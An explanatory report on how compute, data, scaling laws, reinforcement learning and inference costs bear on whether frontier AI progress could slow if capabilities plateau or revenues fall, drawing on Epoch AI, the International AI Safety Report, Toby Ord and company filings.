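# Whether a plateau in AI capabilities or a fall in revenues could slow frontier AI progress

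## What drives frontier AI progress and what could slow it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build these models, and successive generations have become better at mathematics, science questions and programming. Each generation has also taken more compute to train. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), though the word can also refer to the hardware that does the calculating. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year.

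That growth could end if present training methods stop yielding enough improvement for the money, or if AI companies fail to earn or raise enough to keep buying. Few people doubt that a long fall in spending would slow AI progress somewhat, but people disagree about how likely such a fall is and how much progress would continue despite it.

### The inputs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, names compute, data and better algorithms as the inputs to frontier progress (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

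More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data. Researchers have found that a model's error falls by a fairly predictable amount each time compute grows tenfold, and they call the fitted formula a scaling law. The pattern has held across a millionfold range of model sizes, but it is only an observed regularity and could fail at scales nobody has tried.

The datasets used to train AI models have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens of high-quality text (a token is a word or part of one), and the largest training sets are already approaching that size. Developers can add images and video, or use existing models to generate new examples. Generated examples work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

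Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but still beat it on a range of tests. The usual estimate is that efficiency improves about threefold a year, though Bengio and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. These gains multiply with growth in compute, so using five times the compute three times as efficiently is equivalent to using fifteen times the compute at last year's efficiency.

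Progress also depends on researchers to find better methods, and they may need compute to find them. An older Epoch AI essay, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, describes three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insight, which needs little hardware; ideas that only work once models are large; and trying many designs and keeping the ones that succeed. If the last two account for most algorithmic progress, then growth in compute has been driving it as well. The essay calls this conclusion speculative. If it is correct, a shortage of compute would slow progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. Research and development already takes most of AI companies' compute spending, according to Bengio and colleagues.

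### From training to use

Developers first pre-train a model to predict text and other data, using billions or trillions of examples. A pre-training run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

Later training prepares the model for use. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it based on the attempts' scores. When software can score the attempts, a developer can repeat this process a huge number of times with little human labour.

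Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users can often get better answers from these models by letting them compute for longer, so more compute can now improve capability during inference as well as training. This also means that a company has to divide its limited supply of chips between serving current users and building the next model.

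### The loop from capability to money to compute

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, better models make better products, and more people adopt those products. She writes, "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation."

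In Friar's figures, OpenAI's compute and revenue rise together. Compute, measured by electrical power, went from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) went from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar believes that compute was limiting revenue and that more of it would have brought in customers faster. But the figures would look the same if revenue came first and OpenAI spent it on compute. Three years of data are too few to separate the two explanations, and they come from a company that wants to keep building. Both explanations are presumably true to some degree, since the loop between compute and revenue depends on both.

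Revenue is only part of the funding. When Friar returned to the cycle in July, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she listed private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue. She also wrote that companies must plan infrastructure years before they need it, while models and customer demand change much faster. Companies therefore need funding for compute before it brings in the expected revenue. Investors cover that gap largely because they believe the next model will be much better than this one.

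The loop can break at two places, which a simple identity makes plain:

money earned per dollar of compute = capability gained per dollar of compute × money earned per unit of capability

Nobody has a unit of capability good enough to put real numbers into this formula, but it still shows that a fall in either factor can lower their product. If a company spends several times more on training and gets a model that is hardly better, capability per dollar has fallen, whatever customers think of the model. If the new model is clearly better, but customers were content with the old one or a competitor offers something similar for less, the company has improved capability without bringing in more revenue.

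OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may be a small example of capability improving without a matching rise in revenue. Bengio and colleagues note that its technical improvement was in line with the scaling laws, but OpenAI discontinued it anyway. Scaling laws predict a model's error, not how much anyone will pay for a lower one. One withdrawn model is weak evidence, though, since OpenAI went on to sell better models to far more people.

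A plateau in capabilities and a fall in revenue can each cause the other. If capabilities stop improving, competitors catch up with the leading company. Prices then fall towards the cost of serving the model, and investors who were paying for further improvement have less reason to stay. If money runs short while the methods still work, the company trains smaller models and runs fewer experiments. Its next model then disappoints, and outsiders may conclude that the methods have stopped working. A weak new model is not enough to show whether the cause was the methods or a lack of money.

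A reader raised the risk of such a spiral with Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter on AI, arguing that AI is unusually sensitive to investment, more so than the iPhone was. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow progress in capabilities a lot. But he said past investment has already determined much of the compute still to come, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then further advances might have brought investment back. The reader now thinks a damaging feedback loop is less likely. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which gives Todd's estimate some support.

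This delay also creates a financial risk, because companies must pay for orders placed years ahead even if demand falls short. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned of this risk in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. The company said that its revenue depends largely on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its liquidity.

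### The International AI Safety Report's version of the argument

Bengio and colleagues argue that money could become the bottleneck for AI progress. When they wrote, a frontier training run already cost about $500 million in compute alone, and they cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. They also saw low consumer trust and many businesses struggling to adopt AI, which made the returns on investments of hundreds of billions of dollars uncertain. If the revenue doesn't come, companies may sharply cut their spending on scale. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and capability gains would depend more on algorithmic progress.

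The argument is strong because the Report finds the physical obstacles manageable until about 2030. Five more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by roughly 3,000. The Report's technical supplement concludes that energy and chip production probably would not prevent growth at current rates until about 2030, provided investment continues. It is unknown whether investment will continue, and the supplement calls this a major reason why capabilities in the coming years are so uncertain.

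Two parts of this argument need testing. The first is the premise about returns, which rests on evidence from before December 2025. Some later news is better: *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, although growth slowed in the third quarter. The second is the idea that better algorithms could sustain progress once compute growth slows. That works well if researchers can find better methods with the chips they already have, but much less well if the search needs ever more chips. AI systems that do research might ease the shortage of human researchers, but they also need compute.

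The Report puts no probability on a funding failure. It treats everything from stagnation to rapid acceleration by 2030 as plausible.

### Four events that people often confuse

People who talk about an "AI bubble" tend to conflate a fall in share prices, the failure of a company, slower growth in compute and slower growth in capability. Any of these can happen without the others.

A fall in share prices leaves existing AI chips in place. It does the most harm where a company must sell shares or borrow to pay for its next data centre. Much of the building is done by hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which own very large cloud data centres. Todd points out that their revenues tend not to swing with the business cycle, so they could keep investing through a crash. He was less sure of this by the time of the exchange, because more of the investment seemed to come from debt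 and capital expenditure had grown relative to the companies' revenues.

If one AI company failed, the chips it used would also remain. Another company could take them over, perhaps at a lower rent, and hire the failed company's researchers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. That share has probably risen since, because by Epoch AI's figures compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the capacity of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold. The failure of a large tenant could still slow the growth of compute for everyone, because a supplier that had built for it might stop building. Anthropic's compute commitments, contracts to buy or rent capacity in future years, come to roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's account, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear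 it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

Even if spending on AI chips stayed flat, it would buy more compute each year, because the chips' performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Total compute would shrink only if spending fell so far that new chips added less compute than was lost as old ones were retired.

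Frontier AI capabilities keep improving during a slowdown, but at a lower rate. A plateau means that they stop improving, or nearly so, much as passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960. A shortage of money could plausibly cause a slowdown, but a plateau would also require algorithmic progress to stop.

Time horizons are a common way to track whether AI progress is slowing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR estimates time horizons mostly from software tasks. They measure task difficulty, not how long a model can run unattended, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

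The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale that ranks models higher for doing well on harder tests. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166.

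On these measures, capability growth has already sped up once while growth in chip supply slowed. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Yet the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This is only limited evidence that progress can continue when compute growth slows, because those chips go to every kind of AI work and Epoch AI still has the compute for frontier training runs on its fivefold trend. Reasoning was also a new method that happened to arrive at the right time, and there is no guarantee of another when funding runs short.

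## Why larger pre-training runs bring smaller gains

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. The loss falls smoothly but slowly as pre-training runs get bigger, and most arguments that scaling will run out start from this slowness.

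### The scaling formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that the loss followed a power law. For a developer who has plenty of data and picks the best model size for the budget, it is:

L = (C_c / C)^0.050

L is the loss and C is the compute used for training. The constant C_c, about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, is the compute at which the formula gives a loss of 1. Its value depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.050, sets how fast the loss falls.

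With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. If today's run costs $500 million, the next 11% reduction requires a $5 billion run and the one after that a $50 billion run, unless chips get cheaper or methods improve.

Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that floor into the formula:

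L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to more than 400 training runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND, and a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text.

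Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, whatever its length, and partly to its reliance on very small models. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

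Later work kept the rule but corrected some of the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a figure in the original paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 49 times the compute, compared with roughly 90 times with the original constants. A fit to a different collection of text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), implies about 51 times.

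Using 49 times the compute halves only the loss above the floor, while the million-fold increase halves the total loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Using 49 times the compute would halve the remaining 0.15, lowering the total by about 4%. Kaplan's formula has no floor and would give an 18% fall. It makes more sense to measure from the floor, because compute can't reduce the loss below it, but nobody can observe the floor directly. Besiroglu and colleagues put a standard error of 0.03 on their estimate of it, which is about a fifth of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor.

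The formulas also become less reliable the further they are extrapolated beyond the runs they were fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times more compute, and the predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. For a run ten times larger than any before it, the formulas give developers a decent but uncertain estimate of the loss.

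### How much text is left

Under Hoffmann's rule, the text a developer needs grows with the square root of compute, so five times the compute requires about 2.2 times the text. If the developer runs out of new text, the third term of the formula stops shrinking and in effect becomes part of the floor. The developer can then use more compute only to train a larger model or to make repeated passes over the same data.

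*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimated when training data would run out. It used Google's index of about 250 billion web pages as a stand-in for the public web, which it put at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Developers can use perhaps 10% to 40% of that without making their models worse, but they can train on the same text several times, which the paper treats as multiplying the stock by up to five. This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Bengio and colleagues' estimate of high-quality text is far lower, at ten trillion tokens, presumably because it admits much less ordinary text and doesn't count repeats.

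The largest known datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens at the time of the revision and were growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a single training run would use the whole effective stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they do this with frontier models, the text runs out about a year sooner.

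Repeating text cannot increase the supply further, because the 400 trillion figure already includes repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that repeating text, or adding computer code, could make up for losing as much as three-quarters of the original text, but each extra pass over the same text adds less than the one before.

Images and video would help a bit. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion. Even if all of it taught a model as much as text does, it would only quadruple the raw stock, which would delay a shortage by a little over a year and a half if data use grows 2.4-fold a year. Private messages and closed social media would delay it by about as long, but using them would seriously breach privacy and probably lead to lawsuits, and no single company holds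 them all. Paying people to write isn't practical either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

The remaining source is synthetic data, which is text generated by models. Models can produce plenty of it. OpenAI's were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on model output can lose the rarer features of human writing and produce more uniform, less realistic text. Mixing in human text reduces the damage. In mathematics and code, a program can also filter out wrong answers, but it is much less clear how a developer would filter a billion synthetic essays on history.

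Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the shortage of good text through synthetic data, transfer from other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from each token. This seems likely for mathematics and code. For everything else, they admit that their case is mostly qualitative, and the shortage could well make pre-training gains smaller than the formulas predict before it stops them altogether.

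### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In late 2024 The Information reported that the models underlying ChatGPT were improving more slowly. The main evidence was Orion, a model OpenAI was then training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, according to a passage of the report reprinted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. It was not reliably better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Other companies seemed to be having similar trouble. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* pointed out that Google and Anthropic had updated their small and medium models that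 year but not their largest ones.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had meant it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board improvement the name would have required. It was also expensive. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's launch prices.

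Comparing GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 is a bit unfair, though. According to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as GPT-3, while GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much as GPT-4. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the formula predicts a smaller gain for GPT-4.5, because a tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the loss above the floor and a hundredfold increase removes 56%.

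tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, checked this against benchmarks. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, too short a time for methods to change much, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The trend across those models, extended to GPT-4.5, put it on the line or above it. This is a rough check, since it applies one company's trend to another company's models, but it fits Bengio and colleagues' view that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. Pre-training had not stopped working. It had delivered roughly the expected gain, and the expected gain was a poor bargain.

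GPT-4.5's large pre-training run was poor value because new reasoning methods offered a cheaper way to improve models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training. With the new reasoning methods, it could match that model's performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training.

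This would explain why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Doing the same at GPT-4.5's size would have taken time and experiments that OpenAI couldn't spare while Anthropic was ahead in coding. The saving applies only to the final training run, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

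The move towards smaller models had started earlier. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which also ran much faster than GPT-4 Turbo. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* infers from the price and speed that GPT-4o is probably much smaller than GPT-4. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute comes from the largest runs, which did not always produce the best models. Much of the progress in those years therefore did not depend on ever-larger pre-training runs.

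Evidence on the pre-training of 2026 models is limited because developers of closed models often keep the models' size and training data secret. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that developers were still training larger models and that more compute in initial training still improved capabilities, but they did not say by how much. Epoch AI had expected a return to larger runs. Training after pre-training began at about 1% of total training compute, so a company could multiply it many times at little cost. Once it is about as large as pre-training, however, it can grow only if the whole compute budget grows. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Checking this forecast would require a reliable estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

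### From loss to usefulness

Nobody buys a lower loss. Whether diminishing returns matter depends on how a small fall in errors changes what people can do with a model, and Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that it can change a great deal. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the longest task the model can manage at that rate:

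H = ln s / ln p

| Success per step (p) | Steps at 50% task success | Steps at 80% task success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. If people pay for work by its length, as they often do with human labour, this improvement could be worth as much as an earlier, larger gain in accuracy, or more.

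The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues present it as an illustration, and the first two assumptions did not hold in their experiments. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its attempts. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

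To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Models made more new errors when the record contained more errors. Larger models had this weakness too, but models with reasoning training did not. Larger models still lasted for more turns overall, with no obvious sign of diminishing returns, though each family had at most four sizes to compare.

So the formula can be too optimistic, because mistakes lead to more mistakes, or too pessimistic, because a programmer or a model can often find a mistake and undo it. A harder problem is that the steps in real projects vary in difficulty. If one step needs an idea the model never has, the model won't finish the job even if it is 99.9% accurate on the others. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

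Even if the formula holds, lowering the error rate takes more training compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) connects the formula to the scaling laws. It estimates that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute under Hoffmann's original constants, and that halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the feasible task length. Task length therefore keeps growing exponentially as long as compute does, even while the loss hardly moves. How much this helps depends on the customer. In the paper's hypothetical example, a software engineer who checks a coding agent's work every few hours gains little once the agent is nearly always right, while another who wants to hand over ever longer jobs keeps gaining from larger models.

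These numbers also suggest that pre-training compute alone contributed little to the growth in task length. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 49-fold to 90-fold increase takes 2.4 to 2.8 years. Adding threefold yearly gains from better algorithms shortens this to about 17 to 20 months. When Sinha and colleagues wrote, the time horizons METR measured were doubling about every seven months. The comparison is loose, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people rather than by the number of steps, but the gap is large. Either errors on real tasks fall much faster than the loss does, or most of the growth came from something other than pre-training. Reasoning is an obvious candidate. In Sinha and colleagues' single-turn test, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when answering directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100.

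## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning cost

Once larger pre-training runs no longer improved models enough to justify their cost, developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning. RL on problems with checkable answers also teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning.

These two options have different economics. If a company spends F on training, answers N queries and pays c to run each one, then:

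cost per query = F/N + c

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and answers 100 billion queries, each costing one cent to run. Including training, each query costs two cents. Doubling the training budget raises that to three cents, but the extra cent shrinks as more customers arrive because training is spread over more queries. Making the model reason ten times longer instead raises the cost to 11 cents, and extra customers barely reduce it because the company pays for the reasoning on every query.

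### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has made the most detailed case that this shift weakens AI progress. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its starting point. He plotted each model's test scores against the number of tokens it wrote. The reasoning model's scores rose along a straight line as tokens multiplied, so he could estimate what it would have scored with as few tokens as the older model. Any lead it still had at that point came from RL alone, and the rest came from writing up to 30 times as many tokens.

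| Test | Points gained from RL at equal token use | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI researchers Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same data to suggest a roughly even split. They compared the older model with the reasoning model when its reasoning was switched off. Even then, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the older one, a difference that Ord's method corrects for.

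The table covers only one pair of models from one company. RL still mattered, since the older model could not have made good use of 30 times the tokens without it. The split is better read as a difference in who pays and how often. The developer pays once for the RL training behind the small gain, while someone has to pay for the extra tokens behind the large gain every time the model is used.

### What Ord reads from OpenAI's charts

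When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The score rose with RL compute in one chart and with inference compute in the other. Both charts had a logarithmic compute axis, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from it. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord judged that each axis covered a hundredfold increase. A later version of the charts, which Ord reproduces in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, has relative labels that confirm this.

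A hundredfold increase in inference took the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL took it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, and his reading amounts to this formula for the middle range of scores:

score = constant + b × log(inference compute) + (b/2) × log(RL compute)

The constant b is the gain from a tenfold rise in inference compute, about 30 points here. A tenfold rise in RL compute gains half as much, so matching a k-fold rise in inference compute takes k² times the RL compute. Matching a tenfold rise takes 100 times the RL compute, and matching a hundredfold rise takes 10,000 times.

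Ord checked the rule against OpenAI's chart for o3, the successor to o1. In that chart, four tenfold increases in RL raised the score on a version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. The rule also implies that a model with ten times more RL should need only about a third of the tokens to reach the same score, since the square root of ten is about three. OpenAI trained o3 with roughly ten times o1's RL compute, and o3 reached the same scores as o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord has to assume that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL.

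He then estimates how much more RL it would take to repeat the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next, which used to take about 100 times the pre-training compute. Two earlier studies suggest that such a jump is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference. He squares this to get a million times more RL.

The million-fold estimate is sensitive to the exchange rate between training and inference, because any error in that rate is squared as well. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models whose training compute differed tenfold. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens and those with more needed 111,300. That is a 14-fold difference, although the paper gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold. Under Ord's rule, these rates imply that a GPT-sized jump would take between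 40,000 and 400,000 times more RL, which no company could afford either.

### Why reinforcement learning looked cheap

Ord argues that RL could produce such large gains, even if returns are this poor, because developers used so little of it at first. The table extends an example of his in which RL starts at 1% of pre-training compute, with pre-training compute set to 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total for the last tenfold rise in RL |
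|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Under Ord's rule, each row represents the same improvement, equivalent to using about three times as many reasoning tokens. For a company with many users, that improvement is well worth 9% more training compute, but much harder to justify at 5.5 times the compute. A chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its RL compute already matched its pre-training compute. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. In October 2025 he expected that RL could grow tenfold once more without adding much to total training compute. In November he thought a hundredfold increase might be possible.

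After that, RL can grow only as fast as the whole training budget. If the budget grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Further gains from RL therefore depend much more on continued funding than the early gains did.

### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord also explains why RL might scale badly, based on how much a model can learn from each token it processes.

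In pre-training, the model predicts a token and immediately receives the correct one. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information. A model that has already learned a lot can predict most of the text, so the correct token provides less new information, perhaps 3 bits.

In RL on a task that it can only pass or fail, the model learns one thing at the end of the attempt. If it passes with probability p, the result carries on average

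−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail result gives the model at most 1 bit of information per attempt, when it passes half the time. This falls to 0.47 bits when it passes 90% of the time and 0.08 bits at 99%, so training a model to be very reliable yields even less per attempt. Reasoning chains in models of o1's generation ran to more than 10,000 tokens. For the longer software tasks that METR uses, Ord guesses a million output tokens per attempt. At that length, the model gets at most a millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than late in pre-training.

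Ord qualifies these figures, which are upper limits on what a model could learn. A developer can give the model more information by awarding partial credit for intermediate steps. Some bits may also be more valuable than others, since learning whether a program works is more useful than learning the exact wording of a careless internet comment. RL has taught models a great deal despite the low limit, so the ratio of three million can't measure how much worse it is.

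Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning (RL) produces narrower abilities than pre-training does. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody at the company chose, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers. RL can take a model beyond human level at a skill it practises, but DeepMind's game-playing systems learned little from one game that helped with another. If that holds for language models, their scores on mathematics and programming tests will rise faster than their general usefulness. Ord offers no experiment to test this hypothesis.

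### Whether customers will pay

If RL becomes expensive, longer reasoning is the main way left to turn compute into better results. Its cost grows with the number of users and how much each of them asks, so a company can't recover it through growth. If every query used 100 times more compute, customers would have to pay 100 times more per query for the company to still profit. Ord doubts they will, and expects companies to use ten times more reasoning only once better methods and cheaper chips have cut the cost of a token to a tenth. Sales from each earlier round of scaling could fund the next, but he thinks this will soon stop being true for most users, and somewhat later for specialists.

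One commenter objected that longer reasoning lets a model finish longer and more complex jobs, for which customers would pay much more. This seems right for some work. A company that would pay an engineer $5,000 for a week's task may pay $500 to have an AI system do it, even if it has never paid more than a few cents for an answer. So a lot depends on how the cost of running the model compares with wages.

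Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, estimates the hourly cost of AI agents from a METR chart of time horizon against cost. He divides the cost of a task by the hours it takes a skilled person. Human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). The rates are far higher near the limit of what each model can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Since o3 fails half of the tasks at that length, its cost per successful task is about double.

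The chart has few models on it, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were still estimates, which Ord suspects were several times too high. But it still supports the narrower point that METR's published time horizons show the best a model can do at almost any price, and most users would spend much less.

Ord therefore expected a bit of slowing in 2026, while RL and newly built data centres still brought gains, and appreciable slowing from 2027. He has said that compute growth might come to matter about half as much for progress as it used to. He doesn't predict a halt, and he leaves open whether better methods or AI systems that do research will offset the slowdown.

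### Epoch AI's reply

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord, accepts much of his argument. When a model can solve a task at all, extra inference often does seem to improve results more efficiently than extra RL. RL also makes new tasks possible, but largely by letting the model reason for longer, so anyone who uses the new ability has to pay for the longer reasoning.

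The main disagreement is over how long the high cost lasts. Ord looked at the best models when they came out, but a given ability gets much cheaper afterwards. Developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, engineers find ways to produce each token with less computing, and newer chips do more per dollar. Models also learn to reason more briefly. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold per year.

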